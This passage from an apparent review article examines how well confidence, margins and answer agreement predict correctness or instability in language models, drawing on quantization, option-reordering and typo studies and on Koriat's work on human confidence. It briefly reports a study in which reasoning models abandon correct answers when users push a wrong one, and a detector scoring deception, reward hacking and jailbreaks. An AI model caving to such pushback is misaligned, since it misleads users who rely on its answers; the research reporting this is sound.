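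Sending the same requests in a different order changed whether the answer was right on about 1.7% of problems. Seven speed-up features that leave the output unchanged under exact arithmetic did the same on 1.5–1.8%. In one example, a response matched the original for the first 46% of its characters, then inserted an extra word into a restated sentence and ended with 13 instead of the correct answer, 26. Tiny rounding differences caused all these flips, because they disappeared and every response matched the original token for token when Rane switched to arithmetic routines that give the same result whatever else is in the batch.

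A narrow margin predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.89. The margin score was the tenth percentile of the log-probability gaps across a response's tokens. However, response length predicted them almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.88, and longer responses tended to have lower margin scores (correlation −0.76).

Length could matter simply because a long response gives rounding errors more chances to switch a token. If each token had one chance in 10,000 of switching, at least one would switch in 1% of 100-token responses and 33% of 4,000-token responses. Most switches don't change the grade. Restarting the system changed 25% of the texts but only 1.4% of the grades. Rane calls this analysis exploratory and concludes that the margin adds little to the rule that long outputs flip. Comparing responses of similar length would show whether the margin adds anything.

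Models that don't write out their answers avoid this problem. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two Cloudflare decision models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of options. On 2,400 questions, restarting the server, changing the software, changing the batch size or switching arithmetic routines flipped 0 to 0.92% of decisions, while quantization flipped 0.88% to 5.79%. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the bigger model changed 1,000 decisions. It changed 436 from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of six right answers.

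The flips were concentrated among uncertain decisions, with uncertainty measured by the top probability rather than the margin. For the smaller model, the 16% of questions with a top probability below 0.7 accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the quantization format. Every other question had a top probability of at least 0.7 and therefore a margin of at least 0.4.

Knowing that a decision is a near-tie is not enough to predict whether it will flip on a particular occasion. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit version of the larger model three times and compared each run with the same unquantized original. The runs produced 137, 139 and 137 flips, but up to 22 decisions differed between two runs. We would expect this from a noise model, which gives each decision only a probability of flipping.

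### Typing errors

The same concentration appears when the question is altered. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French questions or added keyboard errors, leaving intact numbers and other text on which the answer might depend. They made a lightly edited and a heavily edited version of each question, changing 5–10% of the words in the heavily edited one. Accuracy on the heavily edited questions fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points across six models.

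Yu and colleagues divided the questions each model had originally answered correctly into four groups by margin. In all six models, the group with the narrowest margins had the highest share of answers that became wrong. Because every answer started out right, the result can't be a by-product of right answers having wider margins, but it also doesn't show whether a wide margin makes wrong answers equally stable.

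Confidence measured after the edits did not always reflect the drop in accuracy. When Qwen3-14B gave its top option a probability between 40% and 50%, that probability averaged about 46% on both the original and the heavily edited questions, but accuracy was 51% on the originals and 34% on the edited versions.

### Changing the order of the options

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on stable wrong answers. It tested 41 open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its options. With four options, the orders are ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, so each option appears once in every position. A question flips if the model chooses a different option, not merely a different letter, in at least one order. If a question does not flip, the model gives the same answer in every order, whether right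 or wrong.

One question asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini chose the first option, heat, and was right. But when the options were rotated, it kept choosing the letter A, so its answer became electrical, then solar, then light. Its preference for A narrowly outweighed its preference for heat, which still got a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in those three orders, against 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 for the option at A.

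#### How often answers change and where they go

Researchers often summarise such preferences with a single bias score, based on how unevenly a model's answers are spread over the letters. Ok and colleagues proved that one common score is the product of two quantities. A question that never flips puts one answer on each letter over a full rotation, so only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. If $F$ is the share of questions that flip, $g$ is the distribution of those questions' answers over the letters, and $f$ is the distribution of all the answers, then

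$$\text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g)$$

where SD is the standard deviation across letters. Suppose 20% of questions flip and their answers fall on A, B, C and D in the proportions 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The score is 0.2 × 0.087, or 0.017. If only 5% of questions flip but 85% of their answers fall on A and 5% on each other letter, the score is again 0.017. The first model changes its answers four times as often as the second, and the bias score would not reveal it.

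The margin is mainly related to the first quantity, how often answers change. A fixed preference for certain letters largely determines the second.

#### What a narrow gap predicts

Ok and colleagues tested how well the margin, the probability gap between the top two options in the original order, predicted which questions would flip. They calculated the AUROC separately for each model on each benchmark and reported the median.

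| Comparison | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Flipping questions against all stable questions | 0.85 |
| Flipping questions against those right in every order | 0.88 |
| Flipping questions against those with one stable wrong answer | 0.70 |
| Among questions wrong in every order, those whose wrong answer changes against those whose wrong answer stays the same | 0.76 |

The last comparison, which uses only benchmarks with at least three options, is the most informative. Every answer in it is wrong, so a signal that tracked only correctness would score 0.5. The margin scored 0.76, so the model tended to repeat a wrong answer after the options were reordered if its margin had been wide. The margin therefore measures something besides correctness, though it may measure correctness too.

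The second and third rows suggest that, among answers that never change, those with a wider gap are somewhat more likely to be right. The gap separates flipping questions from stable right answers better than from stable wrong answers, so the stable wrong answers probably have narrower gaps than the stable right ones. Entropy matched the gap in the main comparison, also reaching 0.85, so the result does not depend on looking only at the top two options.

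This test may be circular, because the answer in the original order supplies the gap and also helps determine whether the question counts as flipping. Ok and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a question as flipping only if the answers in the other orders disagreed among themselves. The median AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.82 on the benchmarks with at least three options. It was 0.84 when the original answer was right but only 0.63 when it was wrong, so a narrow gap predicts instability much less well for wrong answers. One possible reason is that a wrong original answer may be the odd one out. If the other three orders all give the right answer, the question counts as stable in this test despite its narrow gap.

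#### Fewer flips without as many more right answers

Across models and benchmarks, flips are rarer where accuracy is higher, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This suggests that the flip rate could be a close substitute for accuracy when there is no answer key. The correlation is partly due to a mathematical limit: a question can flip only if at least one of its answers is wrong, so a model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them. This limit has no effect on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was 75% or less, and the correlation there was still −0.88.

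A correlation between flips and accuracy across models does not mean that reducing one model's flips will raise its accuracy by a matching amount. Ok and colleagues compared two common remedies. Prior correction estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides the letter's probability by that estimate. The other remedy runs each question twice, with the options in a given order and in reverse, and picks the option whose two probabilities have the largest product.

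| Effect on benchmarks with at least three options | Prior correction | Combining both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that stop flipping | 3.5% | 15.9% |
| Questions that start flipping | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| Change in share of questions with one stable wrong answer (percentage points) | +0.3 | +6.2 |

Combining both orders greatly reduced flips, but about 39% of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong answer. In nine out of ten of these cases, the wrong answer was already the model's most frequent choice. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in three of four orders and another in only one. If the first question settles on the right answer and the second on a wrong one, both flips disappear but average accuracy stays at 50%.

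The benchmark results come from open-weight models. Ok and colleagues took each model's most probable letter as its answer, so asking again in the same order gives the same result. Closed models can change their answers even when the question and the order stay the same. When Ok and colleagues asked three of them the same questions twice in the same order, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers, GPT-5.6 Terra 6.2% and GPT-6 Luna 16.8%. When the order changed, the figures were 1.6%, 6.7% and 21.0%. Most of these flips would probably have occurred without any reordering, but without the same-order repeats a researcher would have attributed nearly all of them to the order. Agreement scores rely on this kind of variation between repeated answers.

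### Pushback from a user

Mild disagreement is a different kind of perturbation because it often implies that the model's answer is wrong. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models multiple-choice questions and followed each correct first answer with eight challenges in random order. Some challenges only asked whether the model was sure, while others claimed expertise, appealed to what most people think or suggested a particular wrong answer.

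Suggesting a wrong answer caused the highest or second-highest flip rate in every model. In the noise model, such a message adds an average push towards a wrong answer as well as noise, so there is no reason to expect right and wrong answers with equally wide margins to be equally stable. It may be reasonable for a model to give a user's disagreement some weight, because in real conversations it is sometimes evidence of a mistake. In this experiment it never was, because every first answer was right.

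The results also show that accuracy can be a poor predictor of stability under pressure. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, 95%, but at some point abandoned 347 of its 664 right answers (52%). GPT-5.1 was initially right on 83% of the questions and abandoned 33 of its 578 right answers (6%). Accuracy and stability were closely correlated across the models and benchmarks that Ok and colleagues tested, so the relationship seems to depend on the kind of disturbance.

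Confidence barely predicted correctness in the experiment by Li and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.07 (not statistically significant) and an AUROC of 0.57. They attribute this to overconfidence produced by long chains of reasoning. Uniform overconfidence can't be the full explanation, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged. The values must also have become worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, perhaps because most of them bunched together near the top of the scale. A defence against pushback that relied on confidence values also failed, and random values worked better than values extracted from the model.

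A confidence score with an AUROC of 0.57 for correctness barely separates right answers from wrong ones, but it could still predict which answers will flip under perturbation.

### When a wide margin does not protect an answer

Even as a fragility sensor, the margin needs a further condition. How easily an answer flips depends on the width of the margin and on how far a disturbance can move it. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 can change the margin on a particular question by at most $L$, and the effect grows in proportion to its size. The smallest disturbance that could flip the answer then has size

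$$d = \frac{|m|}{L}$$

An answer with a margin of 4 and sensitivity $L = 4$ can flip after a disturbance of size 1, while no disturbance smaller than 4 can flip an answer with a margin of 2 and $L = 0.5$. Ranking answers by margin therefore gives the same order as ranking them by $d$ only if differences in sensitivity don't reverse the order. Researchers who study image classifiers call this condition margin consistency, meaning that inputs with wider output margins are further from the nearest point at which the answer changes.

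The noise model similarly assumes that a single $s$ applies to every question put to a given model. If the noise had a standard deviation of 4 on the first question and 0.5 on the second, the first answer would have a 16% chance of flipping despite its wider margin, and the second would have a chance of about 0.003%.

Comparisons between models need even more care, because models give scores on different scales. Doubling a model's logits would double both its log-probability margins and the amount by which any change to the question shifts them. The answers would be no harder to flip, but they would look more stable if judged by their margins alone.

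Confident answers sometimes flip, though they rarely did in the quantization experiments by Blagojevich and Sunderland. One 4-bit format changed 11 of the smaller Cloudflare model's 18,125 decisions with a top probability of at least 90% (0.06%), and 28 of the larger model's 19,233 (0.15%). Neither 8-bit version of the larger model changed any decision that confident.

Confidence margins may be more misleading for long responses, because a model's confidence in its final answer can depend on an earlier choice that could easily have gone the other way. In the problem from Rane where the answer changed from 26 to 13 after one extra word, the reasoning in each run may have made the final number almost inevitable. A margin calculated on the final number could then be wide in both runs, while a margin that included the reasoning might detect the near-tie at the extra word.

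## How often confident answers are right when nobody optimises for confidence

Confidence can still help predict whether an answer is correct, even if it mainly measures how easily the answer would flip, as long as right answers flip less often than wrong ones. People who rely on confidence rarely claim more than this. They argue that it takes little compute, needs no answer key and predicts correctness better than chance on most tasks where researchers have measured it.

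Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that neural networks tend to give a higher top probability when they are right, so a low top probability signals a possible error. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that models could also estimate the probability that their own answers were true.

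### Hesitation as a warning

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used only the answers. They ran each of 130 prompts five times on each of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then calculated the entropy of the five final answers. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split has 0.50 and a three-to-two split has 0.67. They treated the majority answer as the model's answer.

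Higher entropy was associated with errors in all four models. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.77) because that model made few errors. Right answers mostly had zero entropy, while the entropy of wrong answers varied widely around 0.5.

The AUROC also varied by task, from 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on school mathematics problems to 0.96 on instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. For these instructions, Arana and colleagues recorded only whether each response satisfied the constraint, so they calculated the entropy from the same pass-or-fail grades that determine correctness. Anyone with those grades already knows which responses passed, so the other two figures better indicate how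 well instability predicts correctness without an answer key. The constraint tasks probably also raise the averages for the four models.

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, gave stronger results. It returns a probability for each possible answer to a question about some material, rather than writing text. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When they kept only the half of Jev's yes-or-no decisions whose probabilities were furthest from 50%, the median accuracy across benchmarks rose from 79% to 93%. With two options, the distance from 50% is half the probability margin, so ranking by margin would have kept the same decisions.

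### A large audit of agreement

A confidence measure only has to beat chance to help decide which answers to check first, but it must be much more reliable to justify accepting answers unchecked. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement is reliable enough for that. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people ran questions through three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They drew 50 random samples per question, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Several people often ran the same question, so Ding could see which errors recurred.

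Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right, for twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. It was positive in all twelve and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, which Ding calls weak. These numbers look worse than they are, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. If a share $p$ of the answers is right and no two questions have the same agreement, then

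$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With half of the answers right, even a perfect signal would have a correlation of only 0.87. The audit's highest correlation, 0.59 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, would correspond to a good AUROC of about 0.87. The lowest, 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, would correspond to about 0.62. The true AUROCs are probably somewhat lower, because many questions have the same level of agreement.

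The practical problem is clearer from the share of errors among answers with at least 80% agreement. The table gives the GPQA results.

| Model and prompt | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

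Suppose we accept only answers with at least 80% agreement. For GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason first, this withholds 41% of the answers and raises accuracy from 58% to 72%. For GPT-4.1, it withholds 23% of the answers and raises accuracy only from 48% to 52%.

GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.48. The difference, 0.41, equals its expected calibration error, so its agreement exceeded its accuracy at practically every level. Its agreement was also worse at ranking answers than GPT-4.1 mini's, with a correlation on the same questions that was 0.18 lower on GPQA and 0.26 lower on AIME. Ding notes that GPT-4.1's scores on GPQA cluster near the maximum, which leaves agreement little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Later training, such as training on human preferences, may cause this by concentrating a model's probability on one answer without making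 that answer more likely to be right, but the audit did not test this.

Other confidence signals were not clearly better. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with stated confidence, and 0.19 with the kind of self-estimate that Kadavath and colleagues used. Fifty questions are too few to rank the three signals.

The exact numbers may not generalise. The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025 and do not reason at length unless a prompt asks them to. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody logged the model versions. Ding chose the main comparisons after earlier analyses, so the p-values for these comparisons are descriptive and do not confirm a prediction. A rerun on 48 questions, with model versions logged, again found more agreement in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), although both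 were 48% accurate. The rerun was too small to confirm the weaker correlation.

In a small check on newer models, Ding sampled ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions from three Claude models, which reason internally before they answer. The results were similar. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of such answers were wrong, and the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, higher than for any of the OpenAI models. Agreement can therefore predict correctness well on hard questions, but we can't tell from a model's size or price whether it will.

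### Why samples agree on wrong answers

Agreement among fifty people who reached an answer independently is strong evidence for it, but agreement among fifty samples from one model is much weaker evidence, because the same learned associations and mistakes affect every sample. If a model gives the wrong answer C to a question with probability 0.9, about 45 of the 50 samples will be C. Drawing more samples only gives a better estimate of that 0.9.

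Suppose every question has two options. On 60% of the questions, a model picks the right option 90% of the time, and on the other 40% it picks the wrong option 90% of the time. One sample is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. The table gives the probability that a unanimous answer is right, both for samples from this model and for independent witnesses who each have a 58% chance of being right on each question.

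| Unanimous answers | Independent witnesses | Samples from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 60% |

When all the samples agree, the answer is not an occasional slip, and ruling out slips adds two percentage points to accuracy here. Agreement cannot identify the 40% of questions on which the model is more likely to choose the wrong option. The samples come from the same model, so treating them as independent evidence is like counting three copies of one source as three sources.

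The errors in Ding's audit recurred in this way. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question. Confidently wrong means that agreement was at least 80% and at most 30% of the samples were right. An average of only 2.5 participants ran each question under the same condition. On two questions with the listed answer B, every participant got C as the majority answer, across several models and prompts. A minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer listed, so a few of these errors may not be errors. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, the confident errors often had no wrong number in common.

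The position of the options is another influence that all samples share. Ding ran 48 GPQA questions in their original order and in two random orders. The majority answer was the same in all three orders for 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and only 35% with GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. Such a preference can produce high agreement, since all 50 samples have the options in the same order.

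Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With only 48 questions, this drop may be due to chance. A fixed preference for some letters doesn't explain it, because each letter was the right answer to 12 questions in the original order.

A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. On 46 questions that both GPT-4.1 and the Claude models had answered, Ding counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same option. The rate expected by chance accounts for how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong.

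| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Predicted by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, or some of the listed answers may be wrong. In either case, agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

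### One threshold on different tasks

Even a single model's accuracy at the same confidence can differ greatly between tasks. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks about what people know, believe, feel or intend. On two of the benchmarks, ToMATO and SimpleToM, Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.90 for about 47% of the questions. Of these answers, 1.8% were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% on SimpleToM. If Jev's probabilities had matched its accuracy, at most about 10% would have been wrong on either.

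Jev was also less accurate overall on SimpleToM, with 59.1% of answers right against 83.6% on ToMATO. Together with the coverage, these figures imply that about 54% of the withheld answers were right on SimpleToM and about 71% on ToMATO. Answers above the probability threshold were therefore right more often than withheld ones, by 11 percentage points on SimpleToM and 27 on ToMATO. Confidence carried some information on both benchmarks, but coverage alone would not have shown that the accepted answers were so much less accurate on SimpleToM.

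The threshold did better on most of the other benchmarks. On seven of the nine, fewer than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, though one of these results rests on just 33 answers. The second exception was OpenToM, where 29.0% were wrong.

Some of the errors on SimpleToM seem to have a common cause. The benchmark includes questions about how people will act, and the right answer can depend on what those people don't know. In a separate test on 200 such questions, Chung and colleagues added a related question about the person's beliefs or awareness, without giving its answer. This alone raised Jev's accuracy from 65% to 80.5%. A model that overlooks the same consideration on many questions can be confident and wrong on all of them.

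Guo, Deng and colleagues found even larger differences between tasks in their detection study. For each kind of misbehaviour, they calculated how well confidence separated Jev's right decisions from its wrong ones.

| Misbehaviour that Jev had to detect | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task) | 0.878 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request) | 0.846 |
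| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong decisions tended to have higher confidence than correct ones. On social bias, the most confident 10% of decisions were all wrong. Jev was asked whether an AI was misbehaving by showing bias, but the labels recorded whether two texts, written about people of different gender or race, differed in a way that fits a stereotype. About 90% of the pairs were labelled positive, while Jev's average probability was 35%. Jev may have answered the question in the prompt reasonably, but nobody could have learned from its confidence that the labels measured something else.

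Calibration errors on separate tasks can also cancel when researchers pool the results. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and its expected calibration error over all benchmarks was 0.047. The median within a single benchmark was 0.168, more than twice the 0.074 that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance with so few items. A developer's claim that a model is well calibrated overall is therefore little help in choosing a threshold for a particular use.

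### Difficulty or correctness

Confidence may vary between tasks partly because it measures how hard a question is. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a signal of difficulty alone could reach an AUROC of 0.83. Bao and colleagues looked for the same effect in real signals, using two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of eight other models that got it wrong.

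The best-performing confidence signal was inconsistency, the share of disagreeing pairs among a model's answers to seven rewordings of a problem. It correlated with difficulty at 0.56 on one set and 0.53 on the other. The entropy of repeated answers reached 0.51 on both. Average token entropy, which is calculated from the model's probabilities as it writes, reached only 0.26 and 0.24. Variation among a model's answers was thus more informative about difficulty than its uncertainty about each next word.

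Bao and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only the problems that a model had answered correctly. Inconsistency still correlated with difficulty, at 0.55 and 0.42. In one example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about complex numbers that 75% of the reference models got wrong. After the problem was reworded, it gave the right answer twice, gave a wrong answer three times, and twice gave no answer that the software could extract.

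This is good evidence that the signals reflect difficulty, but they may also reflect the model's own ability. A model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time, and inconsistent answers to rewordings would then correctly show that it could not solve the problem. Lucky guesses presumably make up more of the right answers on hard problems, so a signal of the model's ability would also be correlated with difficulty.

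In another of their examples, Qwen3-8B solved an easy equation incorrectly in its original wording but correctly in all seven rewordings. Its inconsistency score was still zero, because the score compares the rewordings only with each other. Anyone who trusted the original answer because of that score would have accepted a mistake, although comparing it with the answers to the rewordings would have exposed the error.

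### Passing uncertain questions to another model

A signal of difficulty can be used for routing, which means sending questions to a more expensive model when a cheap one is uncertain. Routing helps only if the second model does better on those questions. In Ding's simulation, passing low-agreement questions up to larger models gave accuracy of at most 36%, compared with 34% for random routing. Using GPT-4.1 mini for everything gave 40%, and GPT-4.1 for everything gave 33%. (These figures appear to average GPQA and AIME, which would explain why they are lower than the GPQA results above.) Routing by agreement was slightly better than random routing, but it sent many questions to a model that was no better.

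Passing the hardest questions to a stronger model is also not always best, because that model may fail too. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 beat the average of two smaller models by 33 percentage points on the hardest problems, 46 on the next hardest and 31 on easy ones, but did 6 points worse on the easiest. They therefore tried passing only questions with intermediate consistency to a stronger model, GPT-5.5. For Microsoft's Phi-4, this beat the best alternative by up to 4.4 points, but for Qwen3-8B it was only 0.3 points better than passing on questions at random.

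Shared errors also limit routing. Chung and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which Jev and language models made the same mistakes when judging texts, so passing on Jev's uncertain decisions improved accuracy less than it might have.

Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. In another simulation, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed and needed 60% fewer samples, with the same share of wrong majority answers. This is unsurprising because the decision depends only on whether more samples would change the majority, and agreement measures that almost directly, whether or not the majority is right.

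All these studies compared confidence with correctness after the models had answered, and nobody had trained the GPT-4.1 models to agree with themselves for the audit. GPT-4.1 mini's 72% accuracy at high agreement applies to answers produced under those conditions. It may not hold for the most confident of a hundred candidate answers to one question, because Ding's data have only one agreement score per set of samples and don't compare candidates. It also may not hold after training for higher agreement. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA questions but was right slightly less often, so higher agreement after training would not by itself be evidence of more right answers.

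## Human confidence and the common answer

Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. In 1975, Asher Koriat of the University of Haifa gave participants pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as "tuun" and "luk", and asked which word meant "deep" and which "shallow". They got 58% right, a little better than chance. Their accuracy also rose with their confidence, from 54% for wild guesses to 66% at the top of a four-point scale, even though it is hard to see how they could have checked their guesses.

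Koriat, in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), explains the puzzle by noting that most participants tended to choose the right translation. Their confidence might have depended on whatever makes an answer attractive to most people, which would correlate with correctness only when most people are right. Testing this requires questions that most people get wrong.

### Confidence follows the popular answer

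Koriat compiled 105 two-option general-knowledge questions and deliberately included misleading ones. His 41 participants, all psychology students, chose an answer to each question and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. He counted a question as having a clear majority if at least 28 participants chose the same answer, a split that guessing would rarely produce.

For each student, he measured the relation between confidence and correctness with the gamma coefficient. If ties are left out, gamma equals twice the AUROC minus one. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that confidence predicts correctness no better than chance.

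| Questions | Number | Answers right | Average confidence | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority right | 35 | 81% | 78% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 53% | 65% | 0.04 |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | 23% | 69% | −0.24 |
| All | 105 | 58% | 70% | 0.24 |

On questions that most students got wrong, those who answered correctly tended to be less confident than those who didn't. Koriat's consensuality principle is that confidence tracks how many other people give the same answer, rather than whether it is right. Average confidence didn't help identify these misleading questions either, since it was higher on them than on questions with no clear majority answer, which students got right more than twice as often.

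The principle seems slightly too strong. Koriat also matched each misleading question with one that a similarly large majority answered correctly. Confidence in the popular answer exceeded confidence in the unpopular one by 15.8 percentage points when the popular answer was right, but by only 4.8 points when it was wrong. If confidence depended on popularity alone, the two differences should be about equal. Perhaps a few students knew the answers to some misleading questions and were confident despite being in the minority.

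The students answered all the questions again after a short break. Their initial confidence averaged 72.5% for answers they repeated and 56.4% for answers they changed. Confidence was also higher for repeated answers on the misleading questions, where students repeated wrong answers more often than right ones. Human confidence therefore indicates how fragile an answer is, much like a model's margin.

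### The self-consistency model

In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat proposes a mechanism that would produce these results. A person answering a question draws a few considerations, such as facts, associations and hunches, at random from a pool that people with similar experience share. Each consideration favours one of the two options and all count equally, so the person chooses the option that most of them favour. "Self-consistency" here means agreement among the considerations behind a single answer, not among repeated answers.

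Confidence then depends on how one-sided the sample was. If $\hat p$ is the share of the sample that favours the chosen answer, Koriat's index of consistency is

$$1-\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

Koriat's measure of consistency is 1 when all the considerations agree and approaches 0.5 when they are nearly balanced. He assumes a sample of about seven considerations. When people in an earlier study listed their reasons, they gave 3.17 on average, but he thinks they had others that they couldn't easily put into words.

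Suppose 70% of the pool favours one answer. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible sample of seven.

| Split of the sample | Probability that it favours the popular answer | Probability that it favours the other answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 8.2% | 0.02% | 1.00 |
| 6 to 1 | 24.7% | 0.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 to 2 | 31.8% | 2.5% | 0.55 |
| 4 to 3 | 22.7% | 9.7% | 0.51 |
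| Any | 87.4% | 12.6% | |

About 87% of people choose the popular answer, although only 70% of the considerations support it. They are also more confident than people who choose the other answer, with an average consistency of 0.61 compared with 0.52. This is because a sample of considerations that favors the less popular answer usually does so by a narrow margin.

Suppose people are asked whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, and 70% of the pool favours Oslo. Then 87% of people answer correctly, and the right answers have higher average confidence than the wrong ones. Confidence has an AUROC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

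If the question is whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 70% of the pool favours Sydney, the table stays the same, but only 13% of people are now right and the AUROC is 0.21. People reason in the same way and just as carefully in both cases. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, just as the noise model of flips doesn't use the sign of the margin.

Koriat concludes that when people rate their confidence in an answer, they believe they are estimating whether it is right but are actually estimating whether they would choose it again. In an earlier word-matching experiment with 100 people and 85 word pairs, confidence in the majority answer rose with the size of the majority (correlation 0.45). Confidence in the minority answer barely changed (0.04), which fits a less obvious prediction of Koriat's model.

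In the model, a person weighs seven equal considerations, but for someone who has lived in Canberra, one consideration settles the question. Koriat also acknowledges that older theories could be adapted to give the same predictions, so the results support the idea of a shared pool more than they support the details of sampling.

### Choosing the more confident of two people

If confidence follows the popular answer, choosing the more confident answer should help on most questions and hurt on misleading ones. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this by pairing participants of similar accuracy, who never interacted. He rescaled their confidence ratings so that nobody counted as more confident merely because they tended to give high numbers. For each question he then took the more confident member's answer, and he compared the accuracy of these answers with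 that of the better member.

The table includes results from Koriat's supplement to *When Are Two Heads Better Than One and Why?*, which also covers the 2008 general-knowledge questions.

| Task | Better member right | More confident member right |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting which of two displays contains an odd pattern | 67.8% | 69.9% |
| Which European country has the larger area | 78.4% | 81.4% |
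| Which European country has the larger population | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| Comparing lines or shapes, most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Comparing lines or shapes, most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% |

The last difference is not statistically significant, but the others are. On the misleading lines and shapes, the best rule was to take the less confident member's answer, which was right 31.9% of the time. Three people did better than two on the odd-pattern task (71.9%), so on ordinary questions the benefit grew with the size of the group.

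Koriat also applied the rule to two answers from the same person. Fifty students compared the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and he took each student's more confident answer. Where most people were right, the more confident answer was more accurate than the less confident one by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points when the answers came from two people. Answers from the same student had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 for answers from different students. Repeated samples from one language model share errors in a similar way.

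#### Pairs who talk

Discussion could correct the errors on misleading questions, because the person who is right can explain why. Koriat tested this in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015) with 40 pairs of students, who answered true-or-false geography questions alone and then together. One misleading statement was that Lima, Peru, is west of Miami. Lima is east of Miami, but people tend to imagine South America directly below North America.

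| | Alone | Together | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, where most people were right | 79% | 89% | 83% |
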